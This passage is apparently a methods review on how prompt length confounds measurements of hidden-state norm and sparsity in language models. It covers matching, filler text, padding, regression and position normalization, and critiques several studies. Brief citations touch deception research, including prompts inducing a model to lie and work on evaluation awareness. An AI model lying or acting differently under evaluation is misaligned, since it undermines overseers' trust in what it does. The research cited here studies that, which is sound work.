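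The experiments covered four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the corresponding base models. Predicted response lengths correlated strongly with actual lengths in the tuned models and less strongly in the base models. Probes trained on one collection of prompts were less accurate on another, but their predictions still correlated positively with the actual lengths. A similar probe could predict how many reasoning steps the model would use on a math problem.

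The information was easy to extract, since probes stopped improving beyond around 16 hidden units. It also predicted answer length better than the models did when Dong and colleagues asked them for estimates. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the tuned models' estimates were only slightly better.

The answer's planned length is part of how the model processes the content, so a difference it causes isn't a length artifact. It can still confound a study of difficulty. If hard questions call for longer answers than easy ones, a difference between their last-token activations may reflect planned length and have little to do with difficulty.

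Prompt length could also contribute to the probe's success if longer requests tend to get longer answers. Comparing the probe with a prediction from the prompt's token count alone would show how much. A successful probe also doesn't imply that norm or sparsity differs, because it can use any pattern in the vector. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests of truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, almost all the information was in the direction of the hidden state.

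### Problem difficulty and sparsity at the last token

Jin and colleagues use the last token to argue that harder inputs produce sparser hidden states. They first posted their paper in March 2026 and revised it later in the year. They compute Top-k energy from the last token's hidden state after the last layer. They vary difficulty in four ways:

- Reasoning complexity: They used MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems in five difficulty levels, and 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which rates difficulty on a scale from about 1 to 10.
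- Answer options: They took multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and raised the number of options from 10 to 15 and 20. The new options were altered versions of existing wrong ones, for example with a sign flipped or a unit changed.
- Conflicting knowledge: They compared true statements with versions that contradict what the model learned in training.
- Context length: They put the same kind of question after 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text.

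Sparsity rose with difficulty in all four cases. In Qwen2.5-3B, Top-5% energy was about 0.06 higher and Hoyer sparsity about 0.04 higher for conflicting statements than for true ones. Sparsity rose with the number of answer options in nearly every subject. Jin and colleagues found that sparsity also rose with difficulty in other Qwen and Llama models, including, for the conflicting statements, some with about 70 billion parameters.

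For longer contexts, the difference appeared mainly in the final layers, while the middle layers hardly changed. A position effect that built up steadily from the first layer would probably have been visible in the middle layers too. Length could instead affect how the final layers convert the hidden state into a prediction.

### Whether length explains the difficulty results

Apart from the context lengths, which are the condition itself, the paper describes no control for token count. Its comparisons still allow a partial test, because length doesn't always increase with difficulty:

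| Comparison | Length of the supposedly harder input | Change in sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Harder math problems | Not reported | Higher |
| More answer options | Longer | Higher |
| Longer background text | Longer | Higher |
| Conflicting statements | Nearly equal in the published examples | Higher |
| One random word instead of a related sentence | Shorter | Higher |

The answer options are the clearest case of confounding. If each option takes six tokens, ten more options add 60 tokens, which equals the gap between the groups in the running example. Full-sentence options would add far more. Extra options also change the prediction, since the model must choose among 20 letters instead of 10. That could alter the last layer's hidden state even if the question became no harder.

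The conflicting statements are the strongest evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. One published example changes "two" to "9" in a statement that an equation shows the equality of two expressions, which leaves the word count unchanged. Another changes "variable" to "Random variable", which adds one word to a 35-word passage. If one extra token raised Top-5% energy by 0.06 and each further token did the same, 17 tokens would cover the entire scale from 0 to 1. Length can't plausibly explain the result unless the other pairs differ in length much more than these two.

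That doesn't establish difficulty as the cause, because the correct answers differ too. The prompt asks the model whether a statement is true or false. The correct answer is "True" for the original statements and "False" for the altered ones, and the last layer's hidden state has to encode the model's choice, so a difference in sparsity could come from the predicted word. Comparing only prompts to which the model gives the same answer would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the answer.

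The prompts about the color of mangoes also count against a simple length effect. They all end with "They are", so in the published wording the last word is the same, and only the context before the question differs:

| Context | Words in the context | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related sentence | 6 | 0.572 | 0.672 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 6 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| Counterfactual sentence | 6 | 0.598 | 0.694 |
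| Random word | 1 | 0.760 | 0.820 |

The prompt with the random word had the highest score, but it should have had the lowest if longer prompts were always sparser. A length effect that always runs in the same direction therefore can't explain both this result and those for answer options and long contexts.

Length could still explain the results if its effect changes direction. Sparsity could fall over the first few dozen positions, then rise slowly over thousands. The mango prompts have only 10 or 15 words, excluding any chat format, and position affects attention most near the start of a prompt. Measuring sparsity at each position in ordinary text would show whether the effect changes direction. It would also be useful to test the question without any context and with six random words.

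The three six-word contexts are a better comparison because they have similar lengths. Among them, the counterfactual sentence scores 0.026 above the related one, about a seventh of the increase for the random word. The order still fits Jin and colleagues' claim, but the table gives only averages, so it's unclear how much the scores vary between questions.

Planned response length could also explain the math results. The multiple-choice prompts ask for a single letter, which keeps the planned answer short. The math prompt asks for the final answer at the end, which leaves room for a worked solution, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. However, Dong and colleagues found that information about response length was strongest in the middle layers and partly faded in the last ones. Jin and colleagues found their clearest effect in the last layer, so planned length is unlikely to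 explain the whole effect.

### Correlations across problems and across averages

On MATH-500, Jin and colleagues report correlations above 0.89 in absolute value between difficulty and each of three sparsity measures, using Qwen2.5-7B. On DeepMath, the correlations are much smaller. The table gives Pearson correlations for the two smaller models:

| Layer and model | Top-5% energy | Top-10% energy | Effective rank | Average absolute value |
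|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.129 | 0.130 | −0.126 | −0.076 |
| Last layer, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.271 | 0.271 | −0.135 | −0.384 |
| Layer 8, Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.072 | −0.089 | 0.052 | 0.027 |

All four measures indicate greater sparsity on harder problems in the last layer, but less in layer 8. Jin and colleagues conclude that sparsity in the middle layers isn't a reliable indicator of difficulty. The reversal also means that the claim of greater sparsity on harder problems applies to the end of the computation, not to the model's hidden states in general.

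The contrast between the two datasets probably comes from averaging. The paper doesn't say how many data points the MATH-500 figures are based on, but those points may be averages for the five difficulty levels. On the same dataset, accuracy correlated with Top-10% energy at −0.915. If accuracy is 0 or 1 for each problem, its correlation with a normally distributed score can't be stronger than about 0.80, so −0.915 suggests that it was calculated from averages over groups of problems.

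Averaging can turn a weak correlation into a strong one because it removes most of the variation between individual problems. If the correlation across problems is r and each level has m problems, the correlation across level averages is roughly

√(r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/m))

With 100 problems per level, this gives

| Correlation across problems | Variance explained across problems | Expected correlation across level averages |
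|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 0.80 |
| 0.23 | 5.3% | 0.92 |
| 0.27 | 7.3% | 0.94 |

The middle row is relevant to Qwen2.5-7B, the model used for the MATH-500 result. For this model on DeepMath, Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷. With 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small. The two datasets may therefore show much the same relationship, strong across averages but weak for any one problem. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is noisy for individual examples.

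If the level figures rest on five averages, they are also less certain than they look, because a correlation of 0.89 across five points has a p-value of about 0.04.

Prompt length could more easily explain a weak correlation across problems than a strong one. Suppose difficulty has no effect of its own, but prompt length correlates with difficulty at a and with sparsity at b. Difficulty and sparsity will then correlate at a × b. If a and b are equal, each needs to be only 0.36 to produce the 0.13 found for the 3B model, and 0.52 to produce the 0.27 found for the 1.5B model. Reporting the problems' lengths and how they correlate with difficulty and sparsity would show whether the correlations are that large.

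Averaging by level doesn't remove this confound. If average problem length rises steadily from level 1 to level 5, even a small effect of length on sparsity can produce a correlation near 0.9 between level and average sparsity.

### The explanation from training

Jin and colleagues think sparsity reflects unfamiliarity. In their account, a model first learns to rely on a few useful coordinates and later spreads the information over more of them, but only for the kinds of input it has mastered. Representations of unfamiliar inputs don't go through this later stage, so they stay sparse.

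To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts. Each training text was a single fact linking two numbered entities through a numbered relation. Some facts followed from others by rules, so the models could in principle infer facts that weren't in their training data. The easy test set contained facts from training, while the two harder sets contained facts the models had to infer.

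Early in training, the average absolute value of the coordinates fell and Top-k energy rose, so the hidden states became more concentrated. Later, both trends partly reversed while accuracy improved or leveled off. The harder test sets produced sparser hidden states only in models that were large enough and had trained long enough. This suggests that the pattern is learned rather than fixed by the architecture.

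Every input in the experiment is one short fact, and the inputs differ in length by at most a few characters, so prompt length can hardly explain why some produce sparser activations. But the experiment used a small model and artificial text, so it shows only that the pattern can arise without differences in length, and doesn't show that this happens in the larger models.

The hardest set in this experiment uses the shortest chains of inference, with only one or two steps. These facts are hard because several answers often fit the rules, and the model has to choose among them. Sparsity may therefore track uncertainty about the next token, which would also fit the results for multiple-choice questions with more options.

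The paper's mathematical explanation is weaker support. It uses a simplified model in which weight decay shrinks the hidden states early in training. Later, under certain conditions, errors on persistently hard examples make the hidden states grow again. But Jin and colleagues trained their small transformers without weight decay, so weight decay can't have made the hidden states sparser in the experiment.

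The analysis also tracks the average absolute value of the coordinates, which falls when the whole vector shrinks, even if Top-k energy doesn't change. The theorem describes the average over all training examples, so it doesn't predict that hard inputs will be sparser than easy ones.

Jin and colleagues also used the sparsity score to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching the examples' sparsity to that of the new question. This beat standard ways of prompting for step-by-step reasoning on MATH-500. The score therefore carries useful information, but part of that information could be length. Matching the examples by token count instead would be a simple way to check.

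## Controlling prompt length by matching, added text and regression

A researcher can deal with a length artifact when building the prompts, by giving both groups the same token counts, or when analyzing the results, by estimating the effect of length and subtracting it. Either way, it helps to first measure how much the groups differ in length.

### The length-only baseline

The quickest check uses no activations. After applying the chat format, the researcher counts the tokens in every prompt with the model's own tokenizer and reports the counts for each group. The researcher then measures how well token count alone separates the groups, commonly with the AUROC. This is the probability that a random prompt from one group is longer than a random prompt from the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to be longer. In the running example the value is 1,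 because every group B prompt is longer than every group A prompt.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether reasoning questions and factual questions produce different hidden states in Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi first compared math problems from MATH-500 with short factual questions from PopQA. Token count alone identified the group with about 96.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994, so any statistic that responds to length would have separated these groups.

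The length-only baseline can vary a lot within one study. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, length alone had an AUROC of 0.81 over all subject areas. The AUROC was 0.49 in one area and 0.94 in another because the prompt templates had unequal lengths in some areas. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of 0.595 for one pair of classes and 0.799 for another. Researchers should therefore compute the baseline separately for every comparison they report.

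An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't rule out a length artifact. Suppose every prompt in one group has 50 tokens, while half the prompts in the other have 20 and half have 80. The AUROC is 0.5 and the mean lengths are equal. But with the norms of the running example, the average norm is 53.2 in the first group and 59.4 in the second, because the average norm rises steeply as prompts get shorter. Plotting the full length distributions is safer.

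### Selecting prompts of equal length

Selecting pairs with the same token count removes the difference in length, but it can discard most of the data. Nabi's strict pairing left only 20 examples, too few to train and test a classifier on hidden states with 1,024 coordinates.

Nabi then added two larger datasets and matched the groups within bins 10 tokens wide. This gave 200 questions per group, out of 97,477 distinct ones. Length-only accuracy fell to about 65%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. If each bin holds equal numbers from both groups, the remaining advantage comes from length differences within the bins.

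Those differences matter most for short prompts. In the running example, the average norm falls from 69.9 at 20 tokens to 61.2 at 29, but by only 0.1 between 200 and 209 tokens. Bins should therefore be narrow at short lengths and can be wider at long ones.

Matching on length also changes which prompts the result applies to. The matched sample over-represents math problems and factual questions that are, respectively, short and long for their type. If short math problems also tend to be easier, the comparison will understate the effect of difficulty.

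Other differences between the groups remain after matching. A classifier using only the words in Nabi's matched questions was 96% accurate, compared with 99.75% for one using the hidden states. Much of the separation in the hidden states could come from vocabulary, as Nabi acknowledges. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) gave benchmark questions and casual requests similar length distributions, but classifiers trained on the last token could still tell them apart almost perfectly by their format.

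### Writing prompts to equal length

A researcher who writes the prompts can give them equal token counts from the start. *StateSwap* (2026) compares two kinds of instruction for multiple-choice questions by reading the hidden state of a special token at the end of the prompt. All the instructions have the same token length, so for each question this token is at the same position with either kind of instruction.

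Two prompts with the same number of tokens can still be misaligned. If one has a two-token word near the beginning and the other has one near the end, the tokens in between are shifted by one position. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) requires each word in a five-word phrase to begin at the same token position as its counterpart in the paired phrase, because "Equal total length alone is insufficient." Comparing hidden states position by position requires this alignment, but a shift of one position rarely matters for an average over 80 tokens.

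Rewriting prompts to match their length changes their wording, so lengthening only the group with shorter prompts will also make the groups differ in style. Rewriting both groups in the same way reduces this problem.

### Cutting prompts to a common length

Truncation keeps the same number of tokens from every prompt. In a decoder-only model, the first 20 tokens have the same hidden states whatever follows them, so the researcher can average over those positions without running the model again. In the running example, this average is 69.9 for both groups.

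If the groups differ over these positions, total prompt length isn't the reason. Finding no difference is less informative, because a math problem often states its question at the end, where truncation may remove it. Truncation also works poorly for last-token statistics, since the last remaining token may be in the middle of a sentence.

Keeping only the last 20 tokens preserves the question, but if the researcher runs the model on those tokens alone, the earlier context is gone and a different content token comes first. If the researcher instead runs the full prompts and averages the last 20 positions, those positions differ between the two groups. In the running example, this average includes the first token in group A but not in group B, so the averages are 69.9 and 42.0, a larger gap than without truncation.

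### Adding neutral text before or after the content

Adding neutral text to the shorter prompts equalizes the totals without deleting anything. In a decoder-only model, its effect depends on where it goes:

| | Text added before the content | Text added after the content |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the content tokens | Later | Unchanged |
| Hidden states of the content tokens | Can change | Unchanged |
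| Last token, without a fixed ending | Same token, at a later position | Part of the added text |

Suppose the researcher adds 60 neutral tokens, also with norm 42, after each group A prompt. The average norm becomes 49.0, the same as in group B. The hidden states of the original content haven't changed, so the added tokens have only diluted the average. They would also dilute a real effect. If something about group A's content raised the norm of its 19 later tokens by 4, the average would rise by 3.8 without the added text but only by 0.95 with it.

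The added text also moves the content further from the last token, which probably weakens its influence there even with a fixed chat ending.

When text is added before the content, the last token stays next to the content and is at the same position in both groups. However, every content token moves to a later position and can attend to the added text. In a model without a BOS token, the first token may also change. In a model like LLaMA2-7B, which has massive activations at the first period, a period in the added text would move that outlier out of the content.

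*RoutePrism* (2026), a study of how the construction of an agent's memory affects its answers, includes a control that adds neutral text on both sides to match both the total length and the position where the question starts. The responses still differed, so length and question position didn't fully explain the effect, but the difference in correctness was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The match was exact only for one named tokenizer, and the same prompts could have unequal lengths under another.

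### Padding tokens

Neutral text is different from padding tokens, which software adds to the prompts in a batch to make them equally long so that they fit in one array. An attention mask has to hide the padding from the real tokens, or the model will process it as input. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reports that even a small amount of unmasked padding shifts a model's activations. Shorter prompts receive more padding, so a missing mask creates a new length artifact.

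The researcher also has to exclude padding from the aggregation. The mask stops real tokens from attending to padding, but the model still produces a hidden state at each padding position. An average over the whole row would include those vectors, and the last position in the row may hold a padding token. As a simple test, the researcher can run one prompt alone and then in a padded batch. The hidden states of its real tokens should agree up to rounding error.

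Correctly masked padding doesn't control for prompt length. A 20-token prompt in an 80-token row is still a 20-token prompt to the model.

Some experiments instead mask filler text from attention but still count its tokens when numbering positions. Yinuo Liu tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), using a task in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a stated code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy was 96% to 99% when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% when it was masked. Liu attributes the lower accuracy to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, a pattern the model never encountered in training. Masked filler therefore isn't a good substitute for ordinary length, at least in this task.

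### Checking whether added text is neutral

Text without useful content can still affect the model. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that placing filler, such as dots or counting, between a question and its answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. Filler before the question didn't help. The model appears to use the positions after the question for extra computation, so filler there can change the model's state when it answers.

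Filler can also affect sparsity directly. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found that inserting meaningless tokens reduced the share of near-zero activations in the first layer's feed-forward block, so adding them would raise a count of active units in that block.

The type of filler matters too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, Liu found these accuracies for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler | Accuracy |
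|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, 4,096 tokens | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, 4,096 tokens | 36.0% |

These figures measure performance, not norm or sparsity, but they show that two fillers of equal length can have very different effects. A control is therefore worth repeating with several fillers, each added to both groups.

Repetitive filler can make a length control too weak. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, compared prompts that led Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to lie with honest prompts about the same 20 facts. The statistic was residual rank, the share of the singular values of a prompt's hidden-state matrix that remains after the largest eight. It is higher when the token vectors vary in more directions. The lying prompts were longer, so Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens before the honest ones until the lengths matched.

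The filler raised the honest prompts' residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lying prompts. This closed about a quarter of the gap, and every lying prompt still scored higher than its honest partner. Nyoma concludes that the remaining gap comes from deception, not length. But repeated tokens are likely to have similar hidden states, which add few new directions to the matrix. Varied text of the same length might have raised the rank further, so this control may underestimate the effect of length.

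### RIDE as a worked example

The RIDE study by Zhang and colleagues, published in March 2026, uses a placebo to control for added text. They gave each question to three models under five conditions:

- No prefix.
- A tag naming the correct subject, such as "[RouteTag=math]".
- A tag naming a wrong subject.
- A meaningless placebo tag.
- An expert instruction, such as "You are a Math Expert. Please solve the problem step by step."

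There were about 200 questions in each of three areas: math, strict output formats and common sense. Comparing every question with itself removes differences between questions, so only the prefix varies. The mean changes in Hoyer sparsity, relative to no prefix, were:

| Model | Early layers, correct tag | Early layers, expert | Middle layers, correct tag | Middle layers, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
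| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.015 | −0.016 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.016 | −0.017 | −0.012 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.005 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the placebo's near-zero effect and no token counts for the prefixes. A string of random characters usually splits into more tokens than a common word like "math", so the placebo may have been slightly longer than the real tag. If so, its near-zero effect is even stronger evidence that length doesn't explain the tag result.

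The placebo tag is too short to match the expert instruction. For math, the instruction probably has about 14 tokens and the tag about six. The table still provides some evidence against a length artifact. If sparsity fell only because the prefix reduced the first token's weight in the average, the instruction should have had about twice the effect of the tag. But the two effects differ by at most 0.003, and the tag's effect is larger in Qwen's early layers.

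A more serious problem is that the prefix tokens may themselves be included in the statistic. Suppose a prefix has m tokens with an average score of p. The n question tokens have an average score of q without the prefix and q′ with it. The average over the whole prompt then changes by

(m(p − q) + n(q′ − q)) / (m + n)

Only the term containing q′ − q reflects a change in how the model processes the question. If a 60-token question averages 0.20 with or without the prefix, and 14 instruction tokens average 0.14, the prompt's average falls by 0.011. That drop is similar to the reported effects, even though the question's average has not changed. The placebo can't rule out this explanation because its tokens have their own scores, but averaging over only the question tokens would rule it out.

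This calculation applies to the average of token scores, one of the two aggregation methods Zhang and colleagues describe. If they scored the averaged vector instead, the prefix and question contributions can't simply be added, because the two vectors may reinforce or cancel each other.

A better placebo for the expert instruction would be an unrelated instruction with the same number of tokens. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control, a placeholder reminder about as long as the real one. Both reminders changed sparse autoencoder features related to structure and instructions, but only the real one substantially raised features for analytical and causal reasoning. The placeholder therefore helped identify which changes came from adding any instruction.

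### Regression and stratification

When the prompts already exist, a researcher can adjust for length with a regression:

statistic = a + b × group + c × f(length) + error

The variable group is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and b is the estimated difference in the statistic between the groups for prompts of equal length. The function f describes how the statistic depends on length, and a poor choice of f leaves part of the length artifact in b.

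For example, suppose group A has prompts of 10, 20 and 40 tokens, and group B has prompts of 20, 40 and 80. All of them follow the norms of the running example, so the correct estimate of b is zero. The regression gives:

| Length term | Estimated difference in average norm |
|---|---|
| None | −16.3 |
| n | −4.2 |
| log n | −0.6 |
| 1/n | 0 |

A linear term leaves a quarter of the artifact because the average norm falls along a curve. The 1/n term removes all of it only because the example was built with a 1/n curve. With real data, the researcher can fit a flexible curve, such as a spline, or measure the curve on ordinary texts cut to many lengths. If b changes substantially when a different length term is used, the result depends on an assumption about length.

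Stratification controls for length without requiring the researcher to choose a curve relating length to the statistic. The researcher sorts the prompts into narrow length bins, compares the groups within each bin and averages the differences. Bins that contain only one group can't contribute, so the share of prompts in the remaining bins shows how much of the data supports the comparison.

A regression can hide this lack of overlap. If all group A prompts have 20 tokens and all group B prompts have 80, no regression can separate the effect of group from the effect of length. If the lengths vary slightly around those values, the software will produce an estimate, but it will depend on extending a curve into a range without data. Near 20 tokens, the average norm in the running example falls by about 1.4 per token. Extending that line to 80 tokens predicts a norm of −14, but a norm cannot be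 negative.

For a continuous variable such as difficulty, the corresponding method is partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of length from both variables:

partial correlation = (r_ds − r_dn × r_sn) / √((1 − r_dn²)(1 − r_sn²))

Here d is difficulty, s is the statistic and n is length. If difficulty and sparsity correlate at 0.27, and length correlates at 0.4 with difficulty and 0.3 with sparsity, the partial correlation between difficulty and sparsity controlling for length is 0.17. Using ranks instead of the original values handles monotonic curves better, but it doesn't help when the groups' lengths don't overlap.

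*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) shows how much such an adjustment can matter, although it controls for output confidence and activation norm, not length. In GPT-2, the correlation between a classifier's score and the model's prediction error fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after a rank-based adjustment. An adjustment using a small neural network gave 0.319, so the form of the adjustment made little difference in this case.

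In the same study, activation norm had a partial correlation of about zero with prediction error, but norm was itself one of the controls. Adjusting for the variable under study removes its relationship with everything else, so this result is not evidence that norm and error are unrelated.

Regression can also be applied to whole vectors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* used it to find and remove a length-associated direction in the hidden states. The AUROC of its classifiers on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The classifiers may have relied partly on length, but the removed direction may also have carried content that differs between long and short prompts. This method also doesn't make norms or sparsity scores independent of length, because both are nonlinear functions of the vector.

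### How SPARK adjusts for length

In *SPARK* (July 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues apply a regression to a statistic they call susceptibility. To compute it, they add small random noise to a prompt's input vectors and measure how much a pooled hidden state changes relative to its norm. They square this relative change and average it over several noise samples and layers. They report that susceptibility depends strongly on prompt length.

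Part of this dependence could come from averaging. If the pooled state is a mean over n tokens and each token responds independently to the noise, the squared response falls in proportion to 1/n. The squared norm of the averaged vector also falls, in proportion to 1 + ρ/n, where ρ is the ratio of noise energy to shared energy from the earlier model. Susceptibility is then proportional to

1 / (n + ρ)

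It falls by 75% from 20 to 80 tokens if ρ is close to zero and by about 50% if ρ is 41, even though the model's response to each token is the same at both lengths.

To remove the effect of length, Zhang, Sun and colleagues fit a line separately for each type of task:

log(susceptibility) = a + b × log(token count) + residual

The residual is the length-controlled score. A residual of 0.7 means the response is about twice as strong as the line predicts for a prompt of that length. Fitting a straight line on these scales assumes that doubling the length always changes the response by the same factor. Under the formula 1/(n + ρ), that factor depends on n, so the residual could still depend on length when a task's prompts vary widely in length.

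They used the scores to choose "anchor" problems, from which they computed a vector to add to the model's hidden states during inference. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had these accuracies:

| Source of the added vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added vector | 82.4% |
| Random direction | 82.6% |
| Anchors with high raw susceptibility | 83.8% |
| Anchors with high length-controlled susceptibility | 84.8% |

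The length control improved accuracy by one percentage point, or five problems out of 500, which is weak evidence that it selects better anchors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't report the fitted slope or the share of variation that length explains, so it is hard to judge the size of the confound they removed.

Length may also be a confound in how they compute the vector. They subtract the hidden state for a problem alone from the hidden state for the same problem preceded by worked examples, so the vector may partly represent the longer context. They propose replacing the problem-only prompt with one that has random examples of the same total length. This would be a good control, but they report no results for it.

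### When adjusting for length removes the effect

Over-adjustment means controlling for something that is part of the effect. In SPARK's graph problems, a larger graph is harder and takes more tokens to describe. If graph size completely determined both difficulty and length, a regression on length would remove the entire effect of difficulty. The residual can still identify problems that are unusual for their length, but it can't show that the model responds the same way to easy and hard problems.

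The problem is clearest when longer context is itself the experimental condition, as in Jin and colleagues' long-context experiment. In that case, the researcher should leave the change in the activation statistic unadjusted for length and compare it with the change produced by neutral text of the same length.

Liu's retrieval experiment used the same evidence and question at each prompt length, surrounded by either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was at least 96% with neutral text and only 11% to 21% with the similar statements. Almost all of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the kind of text rather than its length.

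But the kind of text partly depended on prompt length. Some of the similar statements directly contradicted the evidence, and the average number of these contradictions rose from 0.8 in 512-token prompts to about 50 in 32,768-token prompts. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more had at least one, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to long prompts whose similar statements don't contradict the evidence.

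### Crossing length with difficulty

A crossed design includes every combination of length and difficulty, so easy and hard prompts each appear in short and long versions. Suppose that difficulty raises the norm of every token after the first by 4 in the running example. The average norms are then:

| | Easy | Hard | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 69.90 | 73.70 | +3.80 |
| 80 tokens | 48.98 | 52.93 | +3.95 |
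| Effect of length | −20.92 | −20.77 | |

A study with only short easy prompts and long hard prompts would compare 69.90 with 52.93 and conclude that difficulty lowers the norm by about 17. The crossed design gives the correct direction at both lengths. The two estimates of the difficulty effect differ slightly because the first token, which difficulty doesn't affect, has more weight in the short prompts. A small interaction like this one doesn't mean the model handles difficulty differently in long prompts.

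Jin and colleagues' experiment with answer options could use the same approach by varying the number of options and the length of each one:

| | 6 tokens per option | 12 tokens per option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 options | 60 tokens | 120 tokens |
| 20 options | 120 tokens | 240 tokens |

Ten long options and 20 short ones both take 120 tokens. If sparsity depended only on token count, these two sets of prompts would have the same score. If it depended only on the number of options, prompts with the same number of options would have the same score, whatever their length. The longer options should express the same answers in more words, because adding new information could change the difficulty as well as the length.

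## Normalizing each token against others at the same position

Per-position normalization adjusts individual tokens, whereas matching and regression use the length of the whole prompt. The researcher compares each token's value with values at the same position in ordinary texts before aggregating. A long prompt therefore doesn't score differently merely because it includes later positions.

### Converting token scores to z-scores

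The researcher first records the statistic in a reference corpus, as for a position profile, and computes its mean m(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at each position t. A token at position t with value x then gets the z-score

z = (x − m(t)) / σ(t)

If the reference mean at a token's position is 42 and the standard deviation is 4, a norm of 44.1 has a z-score of (44.1 − 42) / 4 = 0.53, about half a standard deviation above the mean for that position. The prompt-level statistic is the average of the tokens' z-scores.

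Suppose the norms in the running example rise by 0.05 per position after the first token, with a standard deviation of 4 everywhere. The table compares the two groups without the first token, first with no real effect and then with content that raises every norm in group B by 2:

| | Group A | Group B, no effect | Group B, real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average norm | 42.45 | 43.95 | 45.95 |
| Average z-score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

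The z-scores remove the 1.5 that comes from position and keep the 2 that comes from content.

Both groups need the same reference values, because standardizing each group by its own mean would make both average zero and erase any real difference between their averages. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) compares two instructions this way, taking the mean and standard deviation from a set of reference prompts and using the same values for both instructions.

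Dividing by the standard deviation at each position can make the average depend on prompt length again. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 up to position 20 and 8 after that. If every token is shifted by 2, the shift in z-score is 0.5 at early positions and 0.25 at later ones. The average shift is then 0.5 for a 20-token prompt and 0.31 for an 80-token prompt, even though the original shift is the same in both. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this and keeps the result in the original units.

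Outliers in the reference corpus also distort z-scores. In the earlier example, a norm of 600 in one text out of a hundred raised the mean at a position to 47.6. It also raises the standard deviation from 4 to about 56, so a norm of 44.1 would get a z-score of −0.06 instead of 0.53. The researcher can use the median and a measure of spread based on it, or exclude such tokens from both the reference corpus and the prompts.

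### Tokens that never vary

A constant BOS token has the same hidden state in every prompt, so its standard deviation is zero and its z-score is undefined. Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but with a constant of 10⁻⁸, a rounding difference of 0.001 becomes a z-score of 100,000. Dropping the BOS token before aggregating avoids this problem.

The same is true of any fixed text at the start of a chat format. In a decoder-only model, these tokens can attend only to each other, so each has the same hidden state in every prompt. If a system message takes up the first 30 positions, activations at all 30 have a standard deviation of zero.

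### Splitting a hidden state into position and context parts

Z-scores work for a statistic computed at each token. For averaged vectors, the researcher has to correct the hidden states themselves. The decomposition by Song and Zhong, in which four parts add up to the hidden state, provides a way to do it:

- The global mean is the average hidden state over all texts and positions.
- The position part is the average over all texts at one position, minus the global mean.
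- The context part is the average over all positions in one text, minus the global mean.
- The residual is whatever remains, including most of what is specific to the token.

Take two texts, a recipe and a news story, with two tokens each and hidden states of two coordinates:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (10, 3) | (2, 3) | (6, 3) | (0, −2) |
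| News story | (8, 7) | (4, 7) | (6, 7) | (0, 2) |
| Average | (9, 5) | (3, 5) | (6, 5) | |
| Position part | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | | |

The global mean is (6, 5). The recipe's first token is (10, 3) = (6, 5) + (3, 0) + (0, −2) + (1, 0), where the last vector is the residual.

To correct for position, the researcher subtracts the position part from every token, which leaves the recipe's tokens as (7, 3) and (5, 3). Cutting the recipe to its first token now raises the norm of its averaged vector from 6.7 to 7.6, instead of to 10.4 as it would have before the correction. The remaining increase comes from the residual.

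Removing the global mean along with the positional effect changes what a token's norm measures. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a positional vector as the plain average of the hidden states at each position, which includes the global mean. Subtracting this vector turns the recipe's first token into (1, −2), with norm 2.2. That norm measures the token's distance from the average token at that position rather than the size of its hidden state.

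The formulas also require a complete table, in which every text has a token at every position. Song and Zhong used sequences of 512 tokens for the large pretrained models, and Dong, Li and colleagues used about 32,000 samples with equal token counts. If the news story had only one token, the average at position 2 would come from the recipe alone. The step from position 1 to position 2 would then be (−7, −2) instead of (−6, 0), and the position part would include some of the difference between the two texts.

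### A shift in the mean and a difference in spread

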